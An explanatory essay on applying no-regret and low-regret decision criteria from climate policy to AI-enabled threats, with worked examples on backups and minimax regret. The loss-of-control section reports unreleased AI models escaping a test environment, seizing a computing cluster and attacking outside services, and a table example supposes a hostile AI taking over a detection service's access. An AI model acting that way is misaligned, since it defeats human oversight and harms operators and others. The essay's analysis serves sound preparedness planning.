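# No-regret and low-regret measures in preparing for AI-enabled threats

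## Where the idea comes from and how it entered AI planning

A no-regret measure leaves people at least as well off as they would have been without it in every plausible future, after counting all the costs. Fixing leaks in a city's water pipes is a common example. The repairs save water that the city will badly need if the climate turns drier, and even if the climate stays the same, the water company stops paying to treat and pump water that never reaches a tap. Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues (2012), in the World Bank working paper *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, note that cost-benefit analysts almost always rate leak control a very good investment, however the climate changes.

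A low-regret measure may lose a little in some futures but gains much more in others. *Degrees of Change*, a Canadian report on climate warming, uses the term for options so cheap that nobody would much regret paying for them if they proved unnecessary.

People who plan for AI-enabled threats have borrowed the terms "no-regret" and "low-regret". These threats are harms that AI makes easier to cause, faster or larger, whether people misuse the AI or it acts on its own. Nobody knows which threats will become serious, or when, so defences that are worthwhile even if the threat never becomes serious are appealing. Climate planners faced a similar problem earlier, and they used "no-regret" in two rather different senses.

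### Two meanings in climate policy

In the debate over cutting greenhouse gas emissions, "no regrets" was a claim about net cost. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defined the term in its Third Assessment Report of 2001. The report's section *No Regrets Options* defines a no-regrets option as an emissions cut whose direct and indirect benefits are large enough to offset the cost of carrying it out. By convention, analysts don't count avoided climate damage among these benefits, so even a government that expected no climate damage would gain from the cut.

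Options like these appear to bring benefits at no cost, which raises the question of why nobody has already taken them. The IPCC answered with a curve showing the largest output the economy can produce at each level of emissions reduction. An economy already on the curve loses output with any further cut in emissions, while a policy can cut emissions and raise output together if the economy is below it. No-regrets options exist only in the second case, so whether a study finds any depends heavily on its baseline, which is what the analyst assumes would happen without the policy. Studies that worked upwards from particular industries mostly included waste in the baseline, and some of them found cuts with negative costs. Models of the whole economy used an efficient baseline, which guaranteed that every cut would cost something.

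The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives three reasons why no-regrets options might exist. Markets fail, for instance because buyers lack information. Emissions cuts can bring side benefits such as cleaner local air. A carbon tax raises revenue that a government can use to reduce more damaging taxes. The report adds that costing studies usually left out some external and implementation costs. An earlier IPCC report had mentioned a stricter definition, under which a no-regrets policy must not rule out an even better outcome, but researchers on emissions did not adopt it. That definition is closer to what decision theorists mean by regret, which is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best available choice would have yielded.

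The phrase took on a different use in climate adaptation, which means adjusting to whatever climate change does occur. Engineers have to design dams, drains and buildings that will stand for decades or centuries, and climate models often disagree about the conditions those structures will face. For Ghana, Hallegatte and colleagues show that one model projects 20% more annual rainfall by the end of this century and another projects 30% less. They call this deep uncertainty, meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A dam designed to be the best for the most likely forecast can then be poorly suited to the climate that actually occurs. The alternative is to look for a robust design, one that does acceptably well across many climates.

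The economist Stéphane Hallegatte set out five routes to robustness in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008). The examples below come from the World Bank paper and from Hallegatte's 2010 talk in *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change*.

- Choose no-regret strategies, which yield benefits even without climate change, such as repairing the leaking pipes.
- Favour reversible and flexible options: a city that refuses to build on a possible flood plain can change its mind almost overnight, whereas a city that has built there must later retreat or pay for protection.
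- Buy safety margins while they are cheap, as Copenhagen's water managers did when they planned drains for 70% more runoff than the current level.
- Prefer "soft" measures such as early warning, evacuation and insurance to sea walls and dikes.
- Shorten the horizon of decisions, for example by putting up cheaper, shorter-lived houses where flooding may get worse.

AI planners adopted the term "no-regret", which names only one of the five categories. Several of the defences they recommend would fit better under the others. For example, a stockpile of masks is a safety margin, and a rehearsed emergency plan is a soft measure.

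The adaptation wording is also looser than the emissions wording. A strategy that "yields benefits" without climate change may not yield enough to cover its cost, and the definition in Hallegatte's talk required benefits in most climate scenarios rather than all. The European Environment Agency's *Assessing possible adaptation options*, current guidance for European planners, is stricter and defines a no-regret action as one that is worthwhile however much the climate changes. None of these definitions requires the measure to be cheap. Hallegatte and colleagues count sea walls as no-regret in many coastal cities because storm surges at today's sea level already justify the expense.

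In both traditions, the case for a measure depends on whether its other benefits justify it when the disputed danger is left out of the calculation.

### From climate adaptation to AI

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) drew an explicit parallel with climate policy. Climate mitigation reduces emissions at the source. Its AI counterpart, which they call capability-modifying intervention, changes what AI systems developers build and who can use them. Adaptation means reducing the harm expected from "a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability".

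They want more of it mainly because control at the source gets harder as AI gets cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later the company Mosaic said it could deliver the same performance for a tenth of that. They cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Safeguards offer limited protection because users can remove them from models they have downloaded, and thieves can steal models outright. Restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones, as when a filter that keeps virology from a would-be attacker also keeps it from a student.

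Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a chain in which developers build a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation can break the last three links, through interventions they call avoidance, defence and remedy respectively. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff to try to reach its secret files. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails and let very few people open the sensitive files (defence). It can keep some false documents among the real ones, so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen (remedy).

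This framework helps planners list possible measures but not choose among them. Bernardi and colleagues apply it to election manipulation, terrorist cyberattacks on infrastructure and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, and they expressly decline to judge the merits of the measures they list. Some of those measures look no-regret, such as backup power for hospitals, which is useful in any blackout. Others plainly do not, such as a government power to remove harmful AI systems from corporate leadership, which is useful only if companies put AI systems there.

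Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) included the idea in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They call it resilience, the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. An organisation resists a cyberattack by requiring more than a password at login and regularly checking for weaknesses. It absorbs an attack by isolating infected systems and keeping critical operations running on backup infrastructure. It recovers by restoring data from offline copies without paying a ransom. In the longer run, it adapts by reporting incidents so that others can learn from them.

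Bengio and colleagues drew the examples in that list from earlier threats that did not involve AI, which makes the measures candidates for the no-regret label but also leaves the evidence thin. They judge current AI resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested", with relatively mature procedures for responding to cyber incidents, less mature tools for detecting AI-generated content, and little concrete evidence of how well most measures work in an AI context. This gap doesn't weaken the case for keeping backups against fire and ordinary ransomware, which rests on older experience, but the claim that the same backups would hold up against a faster and more capable attacker needs separate evidence.

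Bengio and colleagues also give an explanation similar to the IPCC's for why sensible measures go unfunded. The benefits of resilience spread across society, so each company or agency that might fund it has reason to spend too little. Some money has begun to arrive. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical solutions to AI resilience, and the UK AI Security Institute has offered grants totalling up to £4 million for projects that safeguard societal systems.

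### Four threats

Four kinds of threat recur in this literature, and each calls for different defences. Three of the four facts below come from *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

AI can help cyberattackers find weaknesses in computer systems and exploit them faster. The think tank's August 2026 paper describes the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a significant jump in the cyber capabilities of leading models.

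Impersonation means using AI-generated text, voices or video to pass for somebody else, usually to get money or access. Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI-generated content in scams, fraud and blackmail was well documented in 2026, but systematic data on how common or severe these crimes are remained limited. The limited data makes it harder to calculate what a defence is worth.

Biological misuse is the use of AI to help create or spread a dangerous pathogen. The Institute for Progress cites research showing that models available in 2026 can design working viral genomes and far outperform human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

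Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Limited failures of control have already happened. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. The company's safeguards failed to stop them, but the incident fell far short of an AI takeover, in which AI systems would irreversibly seize control from humans.

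### Planning without a forecast

How much a society should spend on these threats seems to depend on how fast AI will improve, and forecasters disagree about that as widely as the rainfall models disagree about Ghana. Bengio and colleagues consider three paths plausible between now and 2030: progress slows or stalls, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. Even the recent rate can be hard to determine. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress cited Anthropic's own tests, which suggested that its newest models were on a steeper trend, and independent tests by the research group Epoch AI, which showed no recent speed-up. More data can settle that kind of disagreement, but it is harder to predict what would happen once AI does all the AI research. The institute allows that full automation might only keep progress on its present course.

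Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work. If they wait for proof, the harm may come first. A measure that is worth having for other reasons avoids much of this dilemma, because its justification does not depend on evidence about future AI. If AI does advance quickly, the defence is already in place. Timing is another reason to favour such measures. People must develop the tools for a crisis long before it comes, according to *Planning and Preparedness*, a page from the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI at RAND, a US research organisation. The centre's open research questions include which "no regret" investments would benefit societies today, "regardless of whether a new risk materializes".

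*AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), considers five futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement. It warns that a policy can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another. It scores more than forty proposals and keeps twenty that seemed to do well in all five futures, including deploying AI-powered cyber defence and hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. The scores are the evaluators' judgements, though, and a policy that "performs well" in a future may not repay its cost there.

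American policy discussions have used the no-regret label itself. On 18 September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a meeting in the US Capitol on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as a skilled person. About 80 people attended, from government, national security, universities, industry and civil society. The Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (January 2026) records broad agreement on "no-regrets" actions, by which participants meant steps that improve preparedness, awareness and institutional capacity without requiring a confident prediction about AI.

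Participants applied the label most directly to planning. They wanted agencies to write contingency plans for misuse, for loss of control and for the rapid spread of AI into sensitive areas, and to test their assumptions in wargames. In its conclusion the Federation extended the label to clearer ways of describing AI capabilities, stronger contact with AI developers and better coordination between agencies. It also set out six policy options:

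- definitions of advanced AI based on what it can do, with warning signs to watch for
- government capacity to test AI systems and set safety standards
- planning and wargaming
- regular exchange of information with AI companies
- a central hub for coordinating the government's work on AI risk
- closer cooperation with allies

The Federation did not estimate the cost of any of the six options. This hardly matters for a wargame, which takes some officials a few days and builds habits that are useful in other emergencies. It matters more for a new hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which would need permanent staff and the attention of senior officials. Whether the country would regret creating the hub depends on what those people would otherwise be doing. Almost all the options are ways for government to know more and organise itself better. They do not include backups,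 secure logins or disease monitoring.

Many participants argued that uncertainty itself strengthens the case for early planning. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because it also raises the chance that the preparation will prove useless, but the argument works when preparation is cheap or has other uses. In a briefing paper for the meeting, Oliver Stephenson of the Federation looked at a wider set of policies, including export controls and very large public projects. Stephenson was more cautious, warning that some of these policies might be essential if AGI is close but unnecessary or even counterproductive if AI develops gradually.

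The Institute for Progress used the more modest term "low-regret" for its 23 recommendations. One of its criteria was that a policy should impose low costs, or deliver clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. This is a generous test, since it admits expensive policies with clear benefits as well as cheap policies with almost none. The institute put a price on one of its main proposals, a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's centre for evaluating AI. It also recommended investment in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and tighter controls on exports of AI chips, which would reduce chip makers' sales whether or not AI research accelerated as feared.

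## How to test whether a measure is no-regret

Under the Institute for Progress's criterion, a policy can count as low-regret without anyone weighing its costs against its benefits. A stricter test compares outcomes with and without the measure in each possible future. Planners can put these outcomes in a table with a row for each option and a column for each future, then use a few formulas to determine which labels apply to each option.

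### The formulas

Let *a* stand for an option and *s* for a future. V(a, s) is the value that option *a* yields if future *s* arrives, after subtracting all its costs. The baseline, a₀, is whatever would be in place without the measure. An option is no-regret if

V(a, s) − V(a₀, s) ≥ 0 for every future *s*, and V(a, s) − V(a₀, s) > 0 for at least one.

This is the definition given earlier, plus the condition that the measure must leave people better off in at least one future.

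Decision theorists say that an option that passes this test "weakly dominates" the baseline. Dominitz and Manski (2025) report in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that almost all researchers agree nobody should choose a dominated option, provided that identifying it requires no resources. So if a measure passes, planners can rule out doing without it, but they still don't know whether it is the best option left. Dominitz and Manski call choosing among the remaining options "fundamentally difficult" because there are reasonable ways to do it but no single best one.

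Regret compares an option with the best one available rather than with the baseline:

R(a, s) = max over a′ of V(a′, s) − V(a, s).

Here a′ runs through all the available options, including *a* itself, so regret is never below zero. Confusingly, a "no-regret" measure can have a lot of regret in this sense, because it only has to match or beat the baseline, and some third option might have done far better.

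A low-regret measure needs a stated limit, L, on the worst acceptable loss. An option qualifies if

V(a, s) − V(a₀, s) ≥ −L for every future *s*,

and if its gains in some futures are much larger than L. Planners should set the limit before they see the results. Otherwise they can keep raising it until their favourite measure passes.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A company has $1 million to spend on one of two defences. It can buy backups that its staff regularly test by restoring data, or a detection service that uses AI to monitor the network and shut out intruders. Its planners estimate the net benefit of each option over doing nothing, in millions of dollars, under each of three possible futures.

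| Option | AI threats stay near today's level | Destructive attacks multiply | An AI takeover attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested backups | +1 | +9 | −1 |
| AI-run detection service | −1 | +14 | −6 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The backups cost the company $1 million and prevent losses of $2 million at today's threat level and $10 million if attacks multiply, for net savings of $1 million and $9 million. The example assumes that they save nothing after a takeover, which some people would dispute. The detection service catches almost nothing today that the company's existing tools would miss, but it stops many more attacks once they multiply. If a takeover happens, the hostile AI seizes the service's access to the network and uses it to do another $5 million of damage.

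The backups are not strictly no-regret, because the company loses $1 million on them in the third future. They are low-regret if the planners set their limit at $1 million, since the company risks that much to gain as much as $9 million. The service would be low-regret only if the limit were at least $6 million.

To find the regrets, the planners subtract each figure from the best one in its column (1, 14 or 0).

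| Option | Threats near today's level | Attacks multiply | Takeover succeeds | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested backups | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| AI-run detection service | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Doing nothing | 1 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Backups have the smallest maximum regret, but they are still $5 million worse than the service if attacks multiply, the future in which a defence is worth the most.

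### Minimax regret

Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. The statistician Leonard Savage, in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), preferred the word "loss", because "regret" sounded emotional and suggested that people always find out how much they lost by their mistake.

Savage proposed the rule to improve on an older one, associated with Abraham Wald, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. Wald's rule goes wrong when one future is terrible whatever anybody does. In the example, a takeover is the worst future under every option, so a company following Wald's rule would look only at the last column and do nothing, because that is $1 million cheaper if a takeover happens.

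Savage's example is the choice of whether to use a ladder that may be defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit, an injury is a loss of 10, and the job is worth 1 if the old ladder holds. Someone who cares only about the worst outcome throws the ladder away no matter how many tests it passes, because a test can be wrong. Minimax regret also counts the waste of scrapping a sound ladder, which has a regret of 2. If a test is wrong one time in twenty, following its result has a maximum expected regret of 0.45, so it makes sense to trust the test.

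Savage saw the rule as a rule of thumb and did not claim that it finds the best option. He found it most persuasive when the largest regret it allows is small compared with those of the other serious options. By that standard, the case in the example is strong for backups over doing nothing (5 against 14) but weak for backups over the service (5 against 6). If the planners had put the service's loss after a takeover at $4 million instead of $6 million, the rule would have favored the service.

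The rule also ignores probabilities. In the 1950s, Savage imagined an even-money bet that American cars would abandon the internal combustion engine by 1970. Under minimax regret, people should toss a coin to decide whether to accept, although nearly everyone would have seen that the engine was the safer side. In the company's case, if we leave the takeover aside, the detection service has the higher expected value when the chance that attacks multiply exceeds two in seven, or about 29%. A planner who is confident that the chance is 60% has good reason to overrule the table's result. The rule is more useful to a committee that cannot agree whether the chance is 10% or 60%. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, add that public bodies like the rule because a fixed procedure without probabilities protects them from suspicions of favouritism.

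Choosing the measure with the smallest maximum regret offers less protection than it seems to, because an option that nobody wants can change the result. Suppose a supplier offers the company a more aggressive version of the detection service for the same $1 million. This version blocks so much legitimate traffic that the company would lose $8 million at today's threat level. The company would gain $17 million if attacks multiply and lose $10 million in a takeover. The best figure in the middle column is now 17, so the maximum regret of backups rises to 8, while the ordinary service stays at 6 and the aggressive version has 10. Under the rule, the company should now buy the ordinary service because of a product it would never choose. Savage compared this to a customer who switches from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has geese. Anderson and Zachary warn that bidders for public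 contracts could exploit the effect. The no-regret test doesn't have this weakness, since it compares each measure only with the baseline.

Climate researchers still use minimax regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembled 100 model structures from the published literature, derived candidate policies from them, and ranked each policy by its largest regret across a range of futures. Hallegatte and colleagues describe an older application to a planned reservoir in northern Greece. Researchers calculated the best size for the reservoir under 19 climate models. When they gave future benefits the same weight as present ones, apart from an adjustment for economic growth, the answers ranged from 23% smaller to 1% larger than the best size without climate change. They found a compromise size that would cost at most 0.4% compared with the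 ideal choice, whichever model proved right.

Even with the best adaptation, the value of the whole water system could still fall by as much as 30%. Small regret means only that no other available choice would have been much better. In the takeover column of the company's table, the company loses everything that matters, yet backups have a regret of just $1 million.

### Searching for the futures in which a measure fails

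A table can easily compare three futures, but possible futures differ in many ways at once. Robust decision making therefore tests a plan against hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

Hallegatte and colleagues divide the method into four phases. First, the people affected by a decision agree on the candidate plans, the measures of success and the range of uncertainties. Analysts then model each plan in many futures and store the results. Next, an algorithm searches the results for combinations of conditions under which a plan fails. Finally, the analysts look for changes that would fix those failures and estimate their cost. They repeat the cycle until the remaining weaknesses are acceptable. The method uses probabilities only near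 the end, when people can discuss how likely a particular kind of failure is instead of arguing about the whole future.

Hallegatte and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary forested valley that needs flood control and irrigation. A plan for one medium-sized dam does best if the climate and logging continue as before. But if heavier rain coincides with more logging, soil washes into the reservoir and the plan does serious damage. Plans with smaller dams and more forest management bring less benefit in the expected future but avoid that failure.

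The company could test its backups the same way, by varying how long an intruder stays hidden, how many systems the attack reaches and how quickly staff can restore them. If the backups fail mainly when restoring the data takes longer than the company can survive without it, faster restoration would be worth more than additional storage.

AI planners have taken some steps in this direction. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing out a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better, and reports that many proposals run into trouble when someone tries this. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes generating thousands of scenarios by computer. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the suitability of such techniques for the most advanced AI as largely untested. One obstacle is that nobody can model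 how an attacker turns better AI into damage as well as water engineers can model how rain fills a reservoir. Another is the price of a full analysis, which Hallegatte and colleagues put at between $100,000 and $500,000. That would be far too much for a decision about one company's $1 million of backups but reasonable for a national programme.

### Four cheap ways to win the label

A careless analysis can make a measure wrongly pass the no-regret test, most easily by leaving out a future. Without the takeover column, tested backups show gains of $1 million and $9 million and become strictly no-regret. Dominitz and Manski point out more generally that planners who consider too few possible states of the world will wrongly conclude that some options are dominated. But if planners include every future anyone can imagine, no measure will ever pass, because even a backup would cause a disaster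 in some bizarre sequence of events. It is sensible to name the futures considered and attach them to the label, for example "no-regret unless a takeover succeeds".

People tend to omit the futures they don't believe in. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may leave out the future in which AI progresses slowly, even though a measure can cause large losses there. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic interventions designed around the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology. A sceptic may instead leave out the future in which attacks multiply.

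A weak baseline also makes a measure look better than it is. The example assumed that the company had no backups. If it already keeps untested copies that would prevent half the losses that tested backups prevent, the new system adds only half as much protection for the same $1 million. Its net benefits fall to 0, +4 and −1, so it only breaks even at today's threat level. The baseline can also improve without the measure. If an insurer will require tested backups next year anyway, a government programme to promote them adds one year of protection rather than ten.

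The third omission is opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same resources. Suppose the company could spend its $1 million on repairing a faulty billing system and gain a net $3 million in either of the futures without a takeover. Backups would then gain $2 million less than the repair at today's threat level and $6 million more if attacks multiplied. They might still be the right purchase, but no longer an obvious one. Market price is a fair guide to opportunity cost for things a company can easily buy more of, but a poor guide for scarce specialists. If a hospital's only two security engineers spend a month installing one defence, nobody works on the others that month, and the engineers' salaries don't reflect that.

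The last shortcut is to count only the purchase price. If the backups cost another $300,000 a year to maintain and test, five years of upkeep turn the $1 million gain at today's threat level into a $500,000 loss. Lost working time can cost even more than upkeep, although no one sends an invoice for it. A ten-second security check that each employee completes five times a day uses about 30,000 working hours a year in a company of 10,000 people, or $1.5 million at $50 an hour.

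A measure can impose costs on people other than those who adopt it. Hallegatte's talk on adaptation listed better building standards among its no-regret strategies. A later slide, on Paris, showed that stricter standards would save energy and protect people from heat, but would also raise construction costs and rents, shrink homes, and make housing harder to afford for people with modest incomes. Whether the standards are no-regret depends on whether the assessment includes the costs to tenants.

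Similar claims about AI policy need the same check. Charlie Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, argues that whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and transparency mandates would increase security without significantly hindering innovation. The essay *Radical Optionality* calls the burden on AI companies "negligible". These measures could plausibly be no-regret, because most of them require paperwork rather than restrict what companies may build. But a reporting rule is useful only if competent officials read the reports, so the table should include their time as well as the companies' costs.

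Even an honest analyst may be unable to tell whether a measure is no-regret. Hallegatte and colleagues assessed a proposal to protect New Orleans from the strongest class of hurricane, which would cost about $20 billion to build. They first estimated the benefit at $1.3 billion if future benefits were discounted at 7% a year, or $6 billion at 3%, both far below the cost. They then supposed that climate change and sinking land would make such floods five times as likely. At the 3% rate, the benefit rose to $23 billion, more than the cost. After they counted wider economic damage, side effects and the unequal burden on poor residents, the upper estimate exceeded $140 billion. When reasonable assumptions produce such different answers, planners should report the assumptions under which a measure passes instead of a single verdict.

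### How much of the measure

The label belongs to a quantity of a measure, not to the measure in general. Each extra unit has to pass against a baseline that already includes the units before it. For the tenth unit the condition is

V(10 units, s) − V(9 units, s) ≥ 0 for every future *s*.

Suppose an attack has wiped a company's main system. Losing the data would cost the company $10 million, and each backup copy has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. The first copy cuts the expected loss by $9 million. The second cuts it by $900,000, the third by $90,000 and the tenth by less than one cent. If a copy costs $100,000, the company should stop at two, even in a future where the attack is certain. In practice, copies often share a weakness, such as the same administrator's password, so another copy of the same kind is worth even less than this calculation suggests.

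The units that pass can also depend on the future. A chart in Hallegatte's talk shows average flood losses in Copenhagen for different heights of sea defence. With defences 180 centimetres high, losses average about €0.25 million a year at today's sea level and €316 million a year after a rise of half a metre. Defences of 233 centimetres would cancel the increase. But if the sea never rises, the extra 53 centimetres cannot save more than €0.25 million a year. The existing height could therefore be no-regret, while the value of the addition depends mostly on whether the sea rises.

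Planners who use minimax regret to choose a quantity should check their most extreme scenarios most carefully, because those can determine the answer. In *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, Zachary (2016) studied how Great Britain decided several years ahead how much electricity capacity to secure. He proved that if costs rise more and more steeply as the amount moves away from the ideal, two extreme scenarios determine the choice, and the others have no effect unless one of them becomes more extreme. An agency that wrote twenty scenarios to decide how many masks to stockpile could therefore find that only two affected the result.

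### Attackers respond to defences

The tables so far assume that each future stays the same whatever the company buys. Anderson and Zachary make this assumption explicitly. It is reasonable for weather, because building a sea wall does not change the storms that follow. But criminals study defences and look for gaps, and a capable AI system could do the same. The value of a measure a is then V(a, s(a)), where the future s(a) depends partly on the measure chosen.

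Criminals' responses can reduce or increase a measure's value. If companies restore their data instead of paying ransoms, criminals may steal the data and threaten to publish it, which would shrink the $9 million benefit of backups. Criminals may also move on to a neighbour with weaker defences. The company still gains in that case, but society may not, so a measure can be no-regret for its buyer but useless for the country. If enough potential victims protect themselves, however, the crime may become unprofitable, which benefits everyone, including those who bought no protection.

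People other than attackers also respond to protective measures. Hallegatte and colleagues describe how Ho Chi Minh City planned large flood defences and then saw unexpected building in thinly populated areas, perhaps because the defences made people feel safe. The city's flood committee feared that inadequate defences would leave some areas worse off. An organisation that trusts its AI detection service might likewise let its manual checks lapse.

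It is therefore better to define each future by who the attackers are, what they want and what they can do, and then work out their best response to each defence. For example, a future could assume that criminals can run ten times as many intrusions for the same money. It should not assume that ransomware attacks double, because the number of attacks depends partly on how the victims prepare.

### Questions to put to every measure

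- What exactly would people do, and how much of it?
- What would be in place without the measure, both now and in a few years' time?
- Which futures does the comparison include, and which plausible ones does it leave out?
- What does the measure save in each future, and what evidence supports the estimate?
- What does it cost to buy, maintain and use, and who else bears a cost?
- What else could the same money and the same specialists achieve?
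- In which future does the measure do worst, and is that loss within a limit that the planners set beforehand?
- Would the next unit pass as well as the first?
- How would attackers respond, and whom would they attack instead?

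## Justifying AI defences by their value against present threats

Several of those questions are about the future, and planners often cannot answer them with confidence. A popular argument is that they can justify a defence without answering them, because ransomware, fraud, power cuts and natural epidemics already cause losses every year. If a defence prevents enough of those losses to cover its cost, it is worth buying now, and any protection against AI-enabled threats is a bonus. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree to pay for it.

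### The break-even condition

A measure pays for itself against present threats if

yearly loss × share prevented ≥ yearly cost.

The yearly loss is an average over good years and bad ones. Suppose a manufacturer has a 5% chance each year of a ransomware attack that would cost it $10 million, so its average loss is $500,000 a year. A defence that costs $100,000 a year, staff time included, breaks even if it prevents 20% of that loss. If it prevents 30%, the company gains $50,000 a year on average. (These figures are illustrative, as are those for the manufacturer and the hospitals below.)

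This is much easier to check than the table of futures in the previous section because it uses only one column, the present, but it also proves less for that reason. Suppose AI doubles the manufacturer's yearly loss to $1 million but also helps attackers get round the defence, reducing the share of losses it prevents from 30% to 10%. The defence now prevents losses of $100,000 a year and only just covers its cost. If the share falls to 5%, the company loses $50,000 a year by keeping it.

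A company can cancel a defence that it pays for yearly, but not one that it has bought upfront. A system that costs $1 million upfront and prevents losses of $150,000 a year needs almost seven years of similar attacks to pay for itself. Justifying such a system by its value against present threats therefore relies on a forecast, but the forecast that ransomware will still be a problem in seven years is far less controversial than any date for superintelligence.

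### Who the argument can persuade

This justification is politically attractive because people can support the same budget for different reasons. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation, STABL, and set out the views behind it. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects on society. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) is only one, and they call resilience "the most neglected component today". Someone who thinks AI progress is about to stall could support much of the same spending because of ransomware alone.

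In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare resilience with nonproliferation, or restricting who can get powerful AI. Like Bernardi and colleagues, they warn that such restrictions could fail if models become cheaper to train. Nonproliferation also places the burden on AI companies rather than on the people who misuse their products. When worms spread across the early internet and caused billions of dollars in damage, defenders paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at patching, rather than restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this took time, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

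They also say that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, which makes it easier to win those companies' support. But somebody still has to pay for it, and the schools, hospitals and small businesses that need the most help often have the least money to spare.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, Jackson (2026) makes a case that might appeal to governments and companies more interested in winning than in safety. Jackson sets aside the extremes of radical abundance and human extinction and describes four futures between them, in which AI's benefits are far greater, slightly greater, slightly smaller or far smaller than the damage it causes. Jackson then imagines that one country gets advanced AI first, and that a rival gets it later but suffers 5% less damage from it. In the two middle futures, the rival eventually comes out ahead.

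How long the rival takes to catch up depends on how close the damage is to the benefits. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the leader has a two-year head start. If AI does 98 a year in damage to the leader, the leader nets 2 a year and its more resilient rival nets 6.9, so the rival catches up less than three years after the leader began. If the damage is only 50 a year, catching up takes 42 years. The rival's advantage must also be larger than the cost of the resilience that produced it. Jackson's case is therefore stronger the more damage AI does. The break-even argument is useful in the milder futures where his case is weak, because there will still be ordinary criminals and storms.

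### Why profitable defences go unbought

If a defence pays for itself, we should ask why it isn't already in place, as the IPCC did about no-regrets emissions cuts. Economists have debated the same question about energy efficiency for years. Engineers calculate that a better heating system or motor would save its owner money, but far fewer owners buy one than the calculation predicts. Economists disagree about whether the owners are missing a bargain or the engineers have left out a cost.

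In *The costs of "costless" climate mitigation*, an article in *Science*, Kotchen, Rising and Wagner (2023) measured how much estimates of potential emissions cuts depend on whether some measures are assumed to save money. They compared the IPCC's 2022 estimates, which add up the potential of individual technologies, with three leading models of the whole economy. According to the IPCC figures, the world could cut its 2030 emissions by 43% using measures that cost up to $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The average for the three models was 26%. The IPCC figure included a 16% cut that would save money, whereas the models assumed that no such savings existed. When Kotchen and colleagues removed the money-saving cuts, the two approaches differed by less than two percentage points at costs between $20 and $50 per tonne, so nearly all of the disagreement was about whether those savings were real.

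Those options looked free because the IPCC counted only money. An electric car can be cheaper over its lifetime and still be a poor choice for someone who has nowhere to charge it or prefers the way another car drives. The economists' assumption has problems too. Studies of particular efficiency programmes often find they cost much more than expected, while studies of broad environmental policies often find they cost less. Kotchen and colleagues suggest that engineers' cost estimates often need to be raised and economists' lowered.

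When people don't buy a security measure that seems worthwhile, the calculation may have missed a cost, in which case the measure is worse than it looked. But if the measure is worth its full cost and a barrier stops people from buying it, a government may have good reason to remove that barrier.

Suppose the manufacturer is offered a different defence that also costs $100,000 a year but prevents only 15% of the loss. The company would save $75,000 a year, so it sensibly refuses. Suppose each attack also costs the company's customers and suppliers $10 million. The defence would then save everyone combined $150,000 a year, which is more than it costs. The company refuses only because half of the loss falls on others, and a subsidy or a legal requirement could solve that. Now suppose the defence also slows the staff down, costing $60,000 a year in lost time. The full cost is then $160,000 a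 year, which exceeds the combined savings, so a legal requirement would make people worse off overall.

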